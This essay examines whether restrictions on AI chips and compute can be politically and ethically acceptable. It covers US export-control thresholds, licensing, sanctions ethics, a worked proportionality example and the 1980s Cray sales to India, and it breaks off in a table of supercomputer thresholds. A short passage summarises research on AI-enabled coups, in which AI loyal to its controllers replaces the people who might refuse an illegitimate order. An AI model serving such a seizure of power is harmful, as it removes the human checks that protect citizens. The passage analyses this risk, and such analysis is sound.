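# Can effective restrictions on AI chips and computing power be politically and ethically acceptable?

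## What a restriction on AI chips is and what would make it acceptable

A restriction on AI chips is a law or other measure that limits who may buy, receive or use the processors that train and run large AI models. These processors, such as Nvidia's H100, provide the computing power, or compute, for chatbots, coding tools and a growing number of scientific and military systems. Governments restrict them mainly through export controls, which are laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The United States has controlled AI chip exports since October 2022, and China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

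The official purpose is military. When it revised the controls a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies. But hospitals, universities and online shops use the same chips, so a control on the chips affects them too. Even if the control does exactly what its designers intended, a government may be unable to justify it to the people affected, or to keep it in force against those who would profit from its removal.

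### Why governments restrict chips rather than data or algorithms

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why compute is the easiest of these to control. Data and algorithms can be copied with almost no effort. Once a method is published, anyone who has downloaded the paper can share it, even if the original is taken down. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed. A chip, by contrast, can do only so much work per second, and while one person is using it, others can't. Whoever holds the chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.

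Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Inspectors can count chips and compare their specifications, but they can't measure a research team's talent this way.

Finally, few firms make AI chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced class of chips. To print circuits onto silicon, it relied on a type of lithography machine that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the usual type of AI chip. These shares are some years old, but *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found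 that rivals had narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance without causing a major shift in the market. A rule that binds a handful of companies can therefore affect the world's supply. This makes control practicable, but it gives unusual power to the few states that can give those companies orders.

Control over chips still has limits. A finished model needs far less compute to run than to train, so a restriction that would have prevented someone from training a model may not stop them from running a stolen or published copy. Some narrow systems, including military ones, need little compute even to train. Developers may also learn to spread training over many sites or to get the same result from fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues, including three main authors who worked at OpenAI, acknowledge these weaknesses and list the centralisation of power among the risks of the approach.

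### How US rules measure a chip

A law that restricts advanced chips needs a number that separates them from ordinary ones. The United States uses total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step computes D = A × B + C, and neural networks build most of their calculations from such steps. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. In practice, one multiplies the trillions of operations per second on the manufacturer's data sheet by the bit length, the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Weighting by bit length prevents a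 chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the speed halves and the bit length doubles, so the result is the same. A common mistake is to start from the speed for sparse matrices, which is twice as high because half the entries are zero and the chip can skip them. BIS excludes that figure. Coverage of a later rule allows a rough check. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each, which is within about 1 per cent of 15,832.

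The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into the strictest class if its performance density (TPP divided by silicon area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92.

Any such number becomes outdated as chips improve. In 2006 US agencies dropped an earlier measure of computer performance because it equated machines built from cheap, widely available microprocessors with specialised high-end ones, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. AI chips improve quickly enough for the same to happen again. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the doubling time of Nvidia's 16-bit performance at 1.43 years, and at that pace a line of chips at a quarter of the threshold would cross it in under three years. If nobody revises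 the number, the restriction spreads to more and more ordinary products without anyone deciding that it should.

### One sale through the licensing system

Suppose an American supplier wants to ship 1,000 H100s to a data-centre company in Shanghai. The supplier first classifies the chip, which falls into the strictest class because its total processing performance (TPP) is 15,832. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, the licence application must also give the aggregate TPP of all the chips, which here is 15,832,000.

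The supplier then looks up the destination. China, like Russia, Iran and North Korea, is under a US arms embargo. Lawyers call the embargoed countries and Macau the restricted countries. Sales to most of the Middle East also need a licence, but under a policy adopted in 2023, BIS presumed approval for destinations outside the restricted group. Sales to most allied countries need no licence on grounds of destination alone.

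The supplier must next check the end user. An address is not enough, because BIS also asks where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese. The supplier must check the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence, and must rule out military buyers. It must also confirm that the end use is not military and does not involve nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Since the Shanghai company rents out its machines, the supplier has to describe how the company screens its customers and name any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre without taking possession of them.

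BIS then decides on the application. Until January 2026, it would have applied a presumption of denial, meaning it would have refused unless the applicant showed special cause. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review exports to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is below both limits. The supplier must still show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that total exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. If American customers have received 200,000 H100s, at most 100,000 can be exported to China and Macau. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample before shipment.

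These conditions have some odd results. The same Shanghai company would face a presumption of denial if it wanted the chips for a data centre in another country, and so would a seller who shipped them to Shanghai from a warehouse abroad. The supply conditions give American buyers priority rather than guarding against a dangerous use, and BIS defends them by arguing that China's computing capacity should not exceed that of the United States. Someone who accepts restrictions to avoid arming a rival's laboratories may well reject preserving a national lead as a reason for them.

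Duties continue after chips are delivered. Under the January 2026 terms, a buyer that rents out its chips needs BIS's agreement to pass on models trained on them to users not disclosed in the application. Since November 2026, duties have also applied to chips that needed no licence. Suppliers must tell recipients that they will need a licence if they later provide large amounts of compute to companies from restricted countries, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. An owner of chips already installed abroad can therefore come to need a licence by taking on a new customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. These rules are meant to prevent both renting and diversion, which is the passing on of exported chips to a buyer who is not allowed to have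 them.

### How US law applies to chips made elsewhere

If TSMC shipped an H100 directly from its factory in Taiwan to Shanghai, US law would cover the shipment through the foreign direct product rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out. In the November 2024 version, a foreign-made chip had to meet two conditions to fall under US control. First, it had to be the direct product of listed US technology or software, or come from a factory where some essential equipment, which could be testing equipment, was such a product. Second, the seller had to know that the chip was going to one of the listed countries, or to a company anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent was in a restricted country. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a seller could not avoid the rules by choosing not to ask.

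Advanced chip factories depend on American machinery and design software, so nearly all of them meet the first condition. The rules even cover designs that a Chinese company creates itself, using listed US software, for a factory to manufacture. In May 2025 BIS went further and published guidance that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, "risks violating" US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

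BIS has also shifted the burden of proof onto manufacturers. Under the 2025 text, a foundry that exports an advanced processor must presume that the chip belongs to the strictest class. It can rebut the presumption with, for instance, a data sheet from an approved designer or an attestation that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. As a result, a Taiwanese factory and its Malaysian customer must obey a law that neither had a vote on.

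### Whether a restriction works, lasts and can be justified

A restriction is technically effective if it reduces the compute its targets can use, after accounting for diversion, renting and substitution. It is politically feasible if a government can adopt, enforce and keep it, given the interests of domestic groups, allies, third countries and the target. It is ethically acceptable if the government can justify it to those it burdens, including people who pose no threat. Debate over chip controls often conflates these standards, treating disputed evidence that the controls slowed China as an argument that they were right.

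A hypothetical case shows how making a restriction more effective can make it less acceptable. A government forbids the sale of a chip to ten military laboratories in another country. The laboratories obtain it anyway through 20 of that country's 1,000 civilian buyers. The government cannot tell which 20, so it extends the ban to all 1,000. This leaves the laboratories short of chips, but it also cuts off 980 buyers who passed nothing on. Suppose the laboratories then rent chips from data centres in third countries. The government can prevent this too by making every foreign operator investigate its customers, but some operators will turn away anyone connected to the target country for fear of making a mistake. Opposition grows with each step. Sellers lose ten customers to the first ban and 1,000 to the second, and the third measure adds opposition from foreign governments whose companies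 must do the checking.

The government may still have been right to close the gap. A ban on chip sales to ten laboratories that can all buy through a middleman burdens people without averting any danger, which makes it about the hardest kind of restriction to defend. Whether each extension of the ban is acceptable depends on how much more danger it removes relative to the burden it puts on additional harmless people.

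The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that renting out computing capacity lay outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice. The controls have also raised fears of mistakes. One commenter told BIS after the 2022 controls that smaller firms would "over-comply" by stopping legitimate trade. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, but it did simplify them.

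Five questions help to judge whether a given restriction is acceptable. Theories of justice differ on how much each answer matters, but almost all of them require a government to answer all five.

1. What danger does it avert? An answer should name a harm, the people likely to cause it and the part that chips play. "Staying ahead" is a different aim from preventing an attack, and needs its own defence.
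2. Would a narrower measure do? Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute alone and using compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.
3. Who bears the cost? Sellers lose revenue and researchers lose tools, while those who keep their access may gain power over those who do not.
4. Who agreed to it? US law lets BIS issue these rules without prior public comment. BIS argued in 2023 that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, which is a fair reason for speed but does nothing for foreign users, whom no American official represents.
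5. Who can correct or end it? Thresholds age and officials make mistakes, so it matters whether someone outside the agency can force a review.

The cases in which governments, companies and researchers have had to answer these questions, or would have to, are:

- 1960s to 2010s: controls on supercomputers, encryption and security software.
- Since October 2022: US controls on AI chips for China.
- 2025 to 2026: the disputes over selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China.
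- January 2025 to November 2026: the AI Diffusion Rule, a US plan to license AI chips worldwide.
- November 2026: the US rule on remote access to AI chips.
- Mid-2020s: a ban on submissions at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- Since 2025: proposals in the US Congress for chips that report their location, and related ideas for switching chips off from afar.
- Since 2023: proposals for limits on compute that would bind every country.

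## The moral arguments for and against withholding computing power

Critics of chip restrictions rarely call for unrestricted sales. The Cairo Review essay *Silicon Borders* opposes broad controls on grounds of global justice but accepts that states have legitimate security concerns. Supporters and critics disagree about how likely a danger must be before a government may act on it, and how much the government may then burden people who pose no threat.

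### Defence against attack and repression

The simplest case for restriction rests on a duty most people accept, which is not to knowingly supply the means for an unjust attack or serious human rights abuses. Advanced chips can be such a means, since models trained on them may help an army plan operations or a police force watch a population. Some governments would use them in these ways, so states that can withhold the chips from those governments should do so.

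A gun dealer who learns that a customer plans to shoot a neighbour must refuse the sale, even if the shooting is not imminent. This makes refusing to sell easier to justify than a military strike, because just war theory (the traditional principles on when and how states may fight) allows a strike only against an attack that is under way or imminent.

Unlike the dealer, however, a chip exporter usually doesn't know what its customer intends. The argument plainly applies to a weapons laboratory, but it applies to a hospital in the same city only if the hospital's chips, or models trained on them, are likely to reach the laboratory. Supporters of broad controls reply that China's government can order any company or university to cooperate, so no buyer can be counted on to remain civilian. That may be true, but the same government can also requisition steel, electricity and the work of mathematicians,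 so supporters of a ban on chips in particular have to show that chips add a great deal to the danger and that the army could not easily replace them. This is harder to show for repression than for advanced weapons, because face recognition can run on hardware far below the US thresholds.

Some people would refuse to sell even if the buyer could get the same chips elsewhere, because they want no part in the buyer's wrongdoing. This "clean hands" argument gives a company a good reason to turn down a contract with a secret police force. It gives a government much less reason to stop foreign companies from selling to such buyers, since those sales would not make the government complicit.

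### The comparison with weapons materials

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to enriched uranium. It argues that states rightly control uranium, the ingredients of chemical weapons and dangerous biological agents because terrorists could use them to kill on a huge scale, and that AI may soon help terrorists build biological weapons or attack power grids. Like uranium, chips are hard to make, and how many an owner has limits what it can do. As evidence of this limit, the paper cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests. It concludes that governments should know where every advanced chip is and keep chips away from "rogue actors", by which it means terrorist groups and small pariah states.

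Politicians who compare chips with uranium often have China in mind, but this argument supports them only in part. Hendrycks and his co-authors want officials to stop chip smuggling into China, but they also hope that China will guard its own chips, much as Russia secured its nuclear material with American help after the Soviet Union collapsed. They rely mainly on deterrence to restrain another great power, with each state threatening to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival total dominance.

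Chips also differ from uranium in two important ways. Hardly anyone outside a few specialised industries needs highly enriched uranium, whereas people use AI chips for translation, medical research and office work, so a ban on chips would deprive people of far more. And a bomb-maker needs the uranium itself, while a terrorist could use a stolen or published model, and chip controls are a weak defence against that. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want developers to guard their models against theft and train the models to refuse dangerous requests.

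Comparing chips to uranium gives a stronger reason to want a treaty with duties on both sides than to support a ban that one country imposes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and to negotiate disarmament. Many developing countries still thought the treaty locked in an existing hierarchy, as the law student Shivam Kumar recalls in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026). The United States did not even negotiate its chip controls with most of the countries they affect.

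### Time for safety work

The Cairo Review also reports an argument that restriction makes AI itself safer. Developers who are years ahead of their rivals have a "cushion" that lets them test their systems carefully, while in a close race they would cut corners. On this argument, export controls that keep China well behind give American developers that time, which benefits everyone, including people in China.

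A lead over foreign rivals gives developers time to work on safety, but they may not use it that way. Suppose an American company is 24 months ahead of its best Chinese rival and two months ahead of another American company. If it stops for three months to fix a fault, it will still be 21 months ahead of the Chinese company but will fall behind the American one. It can therefore pause without losing first place only for as long as its shortest lead, unless the American companies agree to slow down together or their government makes them. A government that restricts foreigners for the sake of safety owes them some evidence that its own companies use the time to improve safety.

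The restriction may also fail to lengthen the lead. Controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and a rival that fears falling permanently behind may take more risks. This argument for restriction depends more than the other two on what the restricting country does at home.

### Fair gains, coercion and interdependence

The Cairo Review's essay draws on three philosophers for its case against what it calls "silicon borders". It takes from Aaron James the idea that world trade is a cooperative practice whose participants are all entitled to fair gains. On this view, chip controls are unfair because they deprive some participants of those gains. James's own example is international patent and copyright rules. Strict rules may be fair between rich countries, which all own valuable inventions, but unfair to poor countries, which mostly pay to use inventions owned by others.

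This argument is weak when a government loses access because of a danger it created. A state preparing to attack its trading partners has little basis for complaining that they no longer trade fairly with it. The argument is much stronger for a developing country that loses access only because chips sold there might end up in China. That country gives up computing power for other people's security, so in fairness it has a claim to compensation, perhaps subsidised computing time. Since compensation could meet the complaint, the argument does not rule out controls altogether.

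The essay's next argument is based on Laura Valentini's view that coercive economic arrangements must be justifiable to everyone subject to them. The United States and a few companies decide who may use AI infrastructure. This arrangement fails to treat people with equal respect if its effects are severe enough and those who suffer them could not reasonably be expected to accept them.

The coercion argument is strongest for foreign companies that must obey American rules. US law threatens both American exporters and Taiwanese factories with penalties, but only the exporters can vote and go to court as citizens. A would-be buyer in Shanghai who goes without the chips faces no threat, though he has lost an option. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a country also has no international forum in which to contest how Washington classifies it, and no right to an explanation. Kumar concedes that a fairer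 system would still have to sort countries. But published criteria and a right of review would at least let a government argue that officials had put it in the wrong group.

The philosopher Charles Beitz argues that economic interdependence creates duties of justice between countries, including duties about how they share resources. The essay extends this to AI, arguing that compute and large models are becoming as important to an economy as energy or water, so the countries that control them must distribute them fairly.

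The comparison of chips to water may be doubted, because nobody made the world's rivers, whereas engineers designed the H100 and investors paid for it. That gives its producers a better claim to decide who gets it. A defender of the essay could reply that no single country made the chip either, since it depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Export controls also explain only part of the inequality. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) cites United Nations figures that put AI use at about 5 per cent of people in many low-income countries and two-thirds or more in rich ones. He attributes the gap mainly to unreliable electricity, poor connections and a lack of money and skilled workers. Abolishing all chip controls would do little for places without reliable power.

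The Cairo Review also objects to the case for security on the grounds that governments are wrong to "balance" justice against safety, because a claim of justice may be a strict requirement rather than one interest among several. But people also have a strict claim not to be killed by an army that their own government helped to equip. When two such claims conflict, someone has to compare them, even if they don't call it balancing.

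### Whether refusing to sell is a harm

Most of these arguments depend on whether refusing to sell a chip does harm or merely withholds a benefit, a question that economists and lawyers tend to skip. Withholding a benefit needs little justification, since nobody has a general duty to trade, but doing harm needs a good deal.

A baker who won't serve a particular customer may be rude, but the customer can go elsewhere. If the baker also keeps the customer out of any other bakery in town, most people would say he is harming the customer, even if he doesn't hit him or take anything he owns, because he stops willing bakers from serving him. A company that declines a Chinese order resembles the baker who only refuses to serve. When the US government forbids a company to sell, it already comes between a willing seller and a willing buyer, though it has authority over the seller. When it forbids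 a factory in Taiwan to supply a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, it comes close to blocking the other bakeries.

The government's best answer is that American software and machinery helped make the Taiwanese chip, so the government is only setting conditions on the use of American products, as an inventor may when licensing a patent. This argument has some force where the American contribution is large, but less where the only American item is a piece of testing equipment or where the factory bought its machines before the condition existed.

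Withdrawing a supply can also do more harm than never offering it. A hospital that has written its software for Nvidia's chips may be worse off after a ban than if it had chosen another supplier at the start. The same loss can hurt some people more than others. The philosopher Joy Gordon, in *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine*, gives the example of seizing 1,000 dollars, which would annoy a well-off person but might leave a poor family without heating for the winter. Similarly, being denied eight chips might force a university group to abandon its project but would matter little to a cloud company that already has 100,000.

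### What the ethics of sanctions adds

Philosophers have mostly addressed such questions in writing about economic sanctions. Gordon's late-1990s essay compares sanctions with a siege, in which soldiers eat first and the weakest civilians die first, so the method hurts those with the least influence on their rulers. Her main case was Iraq, where she cited an estimate that sanctions had killed 237,000 young children. Household surveys after 2003 cast serious doubt on figures of that size, but her moral point does not depend on the exact number.

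Chip controls are meant to work differently from a siege. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* distinguishes sanctions that pressure a population, in the hope that it will turn against its government, from those that directly deny a government the resources for some policy. Chip controls are mostly the second kind. They would work even if no Chinese civilian noticed them, so nobody can accuse their designers of using civilian suffering as a tool. Civilians lose out as a side effect, which is easier to excuse, though the designers can foresee it.

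Many writers judge sanctions by tests borrowed from just war theory. One test is just cause, which in its strict form requires an actual or imminent attack or extremely serious abuses of human rights. Chip controls do badly on this strict test because most of them aim at dangers that may arise years later. Gordon rejected a similar justification for the sanctions on Iraq, whose government was accused of having the means to make chemical and biological weapons. She pointed out that any country that produces medicines or pesticides has those means. Similarly, any country with a large data centre could be said to have the means to cause the harms that chip controls are meant to prevent.

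The usual reply is that decisions about whom to trade with need not follow the rules for killing people, and that a gun dealer may refuse a sale long before any shooting starts. This is convincing when a state withholds its own goods. But a state that obstructs trade between foreigners is doing more than declining to take part, so it needs evidence of a definite danger.

A measure passes the test of necessity only if no less coercive one would do. Under the principle of discrimination, a state may target only those responsible for the wrong. Michael Walzer, whose version most writers on sanctions follow, also requires the state to reduce harm to bystanders even if this places some burden on the state. For chip controls, this would mean paying for enough licensing officers to answer a hospital's application quickly. A government that leaves harmless applicants waiting for a year because it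 has not hired staff fails Walzer's requirement, even if it has good reasons to restrict laboratories.

Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers propose a more lenient standard. They argue that a state may temporarily make daily life worse for innocent people to protect the more basic rights of others, provided it does not endanger those people's survival or seriously damage their health. A shortage of AI chips will usually stay within those limits on harm. But the standard is meant for temporary hardship, and the United States has set no date or condition for ending its controls on China.

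Scholars disagree about whether narrow sanctions escape the objections to broad ones. *Economic sanctions and just war theory* (2024) defends bans on goods that help governments violate human rights. It finds such bans proportionate and discriminating, but finds too little evidence to say whether they are likely to succeed. Gordon's *Smart Sanctions Revisited* (2011) finds practical and humanitarian difficulties with every type of targeted sanction, and in some cases a lack of due process. The political scientists Bryan Early and Marcus Schulzke doubt that many targeted sanctions would pass the tests of just war theory.

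Pattison (2015), in *The Morality of Sanctions*, gives supporters of chip controls their most useful defence. He argues that when a state responds to aggression or mass atrocities, some innocent people will suffer whatever it does, and that sanctions may spread the suffering more fairly than war or inaction. Continuing to sell chips also harms innocent people if an army uses the chips to commit atrocities. It may be fairer for a million people to put up with slower software than for a thousand to die. However, this defence applies only when there is a real prospect of aggression or atrocity.

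### A worked judgement of proportionality

A ban is proportionate if the harm it prevents sufficiently outweighs the harm it does. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, only good that is part of the just cause counts as a benefit, so extra profits for American companies do not count. All harms count, including those to the restricting country's own citizens and to neutral states.

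Return to the country with 1,000 civilian chip buyers, of whom 20 secretly supply military laboratories. Its neighbour considers a ban on sales to all 1,000. The following figures are invented:

- Without the ban, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the laboratories' work leads to an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is therefore 1,000 deaths a year.
- The ban reduces this danger by 30 per cent, because the laboratories find some chips elsewhere. It prevents 300 expected deaths a year.
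- Each of the 980 harmless buyers does work, such as medical research, that saves one life every ten years. The ban costs 98 lives a year.
- The ban must prevent at least twice as many deaths as it causes, or 196. Jeff McMahan, whom Pattison cites, requires the harm inflicted to be "substantially less" than the harm prevented, and a factor of two is one way to read that.

On these assumptions the ban passes, since 300 is more than 196. The table below shows the results for different likelihoods of an attack and different levels of effectiveness of the ban.

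| Yearly chance of an attack | Deaths prevented if the ban removes 30% of the danger | Deaths prevented if it removes 10% | Does the ban pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1,000 | Yes, in both cases |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 100 | Only at 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 10 | No, in neither case |

The result depends most on how likely the attack is. If the likelihood is 1 in 10,000, even a perfect ban would prevent only 100 deaths and would fail. If it is 1 in 100, even a leaky ban passes easily. Between these, the result also depends on how effective the ban is and whether refusal counts as a harm. Someone who gives a withheld benefit half the weight of a harm would require the ban to prevent only 98 deaths, and would accept the ban in the middle row even if it were 10 per cent effective. Overcompliance can have the opposite effect. If nervous suppliers turned away another 600 harmless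 users in neutral countries, the ban would cause 158 deaths and would have to prevent 316, so it would fail even if it were 30 per cent effective.

Much of the moral dispute over chip controls is about the probability of an attack that has never happened. Informed people may differ about that probability by a factor of a hundred. Experts can get some idea of how well a ban works by counting chips and tracing smugglers, but they have no comparable way to measure how likely such an attack is.

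A ban can also be acceptable as a whole and still be too broad. Suppose that 15 of the 20 secret suppliers are among the 100 largest buyers, and that a ban on those 100 alone would remove 25 per cent of the danger. At the original likelihood of 1 in 1,000, it would prevent 250 deaths and cause 8.5. Extending it to the other 900 buyers would prevent only 50 more deaths and cause another 89.5. The government should therefore ban sales only to the large buyers, even though the total ban looked acceptable.

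### The right to share in scientific progress

Adding up lives in this way leaves out the possibility that people have a right to computing power. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications, and commits states to recognise the value of international cooperation in science. If researchers now need computing power to take part in science, a state that denies it to them interferes with this right and has to justify doing so. The covenant permits limits only if they are set by law, are compatible with the nature of the right, and serve solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

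This argument has little legal force against the United States, which signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it. The Netherlands and Japan have ratified it, and both restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. In 1997 the UN committee that monitors the covenant stated that governments imposing sanctions must take full account of economic, social and cultural rights in the country affected. Still, a right to the benefits of science does not obviously include a right to a particular processor. A patient can benefit from a new medicine wherever it was designed. A scientist who wants to check or improve an AI model has a stronger complaint, because she cannot take part in the research without computing power.

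Trade law offers little more protection. It allows exceptions for national security, and the United States maintains that each state may judge for itself when they apply. A World Trade Organization panel rejected that view in a dispute over Russian transit restrictions, according to Völkerrechtsblog, but left governments wide discretion. No panel has yet ruled on AI chips. The right to science therefore works mainly as a moral demand that governments give reasons for cutting researchers off and exempt them where it is safe to do so.

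### Concentration of power

Each side also warns that the other's policy would put too much power in too few hands. Opponents of restriction argue that it would favor the firms that already have compute. Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, a report for the AI Now Institute, argued that control over scarce chips increases the economic and political power of companies that already dominate the technology industry. Export controls extend this inequality across borders. If only a few American firms can build the most capable systems, everyone else has to use them on those firms' terms, and the US government can tell the firms whom to serve.

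Ereli draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman to explain that a state controlling a hub others must pass through can observe their activity and cut them off. It may not need to carry out the threat of cutting them off. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, according to Ereli, American negotiators combined access to chips with security guarantees, investment and political alignment. A government that acquired this power to keep chips from an enemy can thus also use it to bargain with friendly states.

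Supporters of restriction fear what the governments buying the chips would do with them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that well-enforced controls would largely determine whether China obtained millions of chips and caught up with the United States. Even if China only matched the United States, he thought, it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a monopoly on the most advanced AI could use it for surveillance so extensive that nobody could ever overthrow the regime. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from their exclusion, just as Nvidia gains from selling to them. These interests do not show that either side's argument is wrong, but they are reasons to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

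Power can be abused in a democracy too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, and would not refuse if its controllers had made it loyal to themselves. The head of an AI company or of a government could use such AI to seize power in the United States as well as in China. A larger American lead might increase the danger, because fewer outsiders would have AI systems they could use to resist.

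Selling chips to the Chinese government is a poor remedy for concentrated power. It would create a second centre of power without giving ordinary people in either country more control over the first. The two might restrain each other abroad, but each could still do as it liked at home. Selling to universities and independent companies in many countries spreads power more widely, and denying them chips weakens an authoritarian government only if they would otherwise pass the chips on to it. The concern about power therefore supports refusing to equip the armies and security services of authoritarian states, but it counts against a ban that also covers everyone else.

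It also gives the restricting country duties at home. Publicly funded compute is one common proposal, but Vipra and Myers West noted that the original plan for a US national research resource would have amounted to contracts with one or a few of the large cloud companies. Open models, which anyone with enough chips can run, would reduce those companies' control, but they would also be available to the terrorists whom Hendrycks and his colleagues want to stop. Independent oversight avoids that drawback. If a government asks the rest of the world to accept that a few of its companies will hold the most powerful systems, it should at least let courts, legislators and outside inspectors check what those companies and its own officials do with them.

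## Earlier controls on supercomputers, encryption and security software

The United States restricted foreign access to computers for decades before AI chips existed. In the 1960s it withheld a Control Data computer from France, an ally, to slow French work on nuclear weapons. The Cairo Review traces the present controls to a 1980s dispute over selling India a supercomputer. The US government later also tried to control encryption software and hacking tools. These restrictions are now old enough to assess whether each one kept the technology from anyone and whether the people it burdened tolerated it.

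### The Cray that India bought and the one it did not

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. India wanted the American two-processor Cray XMP-24 to forecast the monsoon. A supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, while weaker machines needed more than 150 hours, by which time most of the ten days had passed. But a supercomputer could also help design nuclear weapons, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union. American negotiators at first wanted Americans to operate the computer and inspect it without warning. India objected that this infringed its sovereignty, and showed interest in a Japanese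 model.

In October 1987 India and the United States settled on a weaker Cray, the single-processor XMP-14. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million. The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) records that a member of parliament asked why India had accepted an inferior machine. A minister replied that it met India's needs and used the same processors as the larger model. The national weather centre, NCMRWF, dedicated the computer in March 1989.

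This compromise seems to have worked as a narrow restriction, giving forecasters their computer while keeping weapons designers from using it. Indian newspapers reported in 1992 that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted the Cray for calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles, according to Stuart Auerbach's *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993).

A second sale fell through. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials then argued for two years about how to prevent its military use, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. Cray could not find another buyer for the machine, whose technology was by then 11 years old, and used it to test spare parts.

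By that time India had an alternative that it could use for nuclear work without American monitoring. The government set up an agency, C-DAC, in 1988 to design a supercomputer, and the first model, PARAM, appeared in 1991, according to Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer*. C-DAC's engineers built it by linking as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, and that a PARAM cost $350,000.

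Cray complained that Washington had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, a group campaigning against nuclear proliferation, thought the outcome vindicated the policy. He argued that if a man can make his own pistol, you still need not sell him an assault rifle. Both overstated their case. Buyers of a PARAM had to write their own programs, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*, and only four of the 30 sales were foreign, according to the India Environment Portal's copy of the same article. The refusal did not last either. Wisconsin Project's *Made in America* reports that IBM installed a supercomputer at the Bangalore institute in 1994 under an American licence.

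India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and it is unclear how much difference another Cray supercomputer would have made. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, that the first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules. Supercomputers mainly help countries refine their weapons once they have test data. India had accepted a limit on the power of its first machine but would not wait indefinitely for the second. By making India wait, the United States lost the chance to attach conditions to that computer.

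### A threshold that rose a thousandfold

Few sales received as much attention as India's. Most depended on whether the computer exceeded a set number of MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the main steps for countries such as China, India and Russia.

| In force from | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
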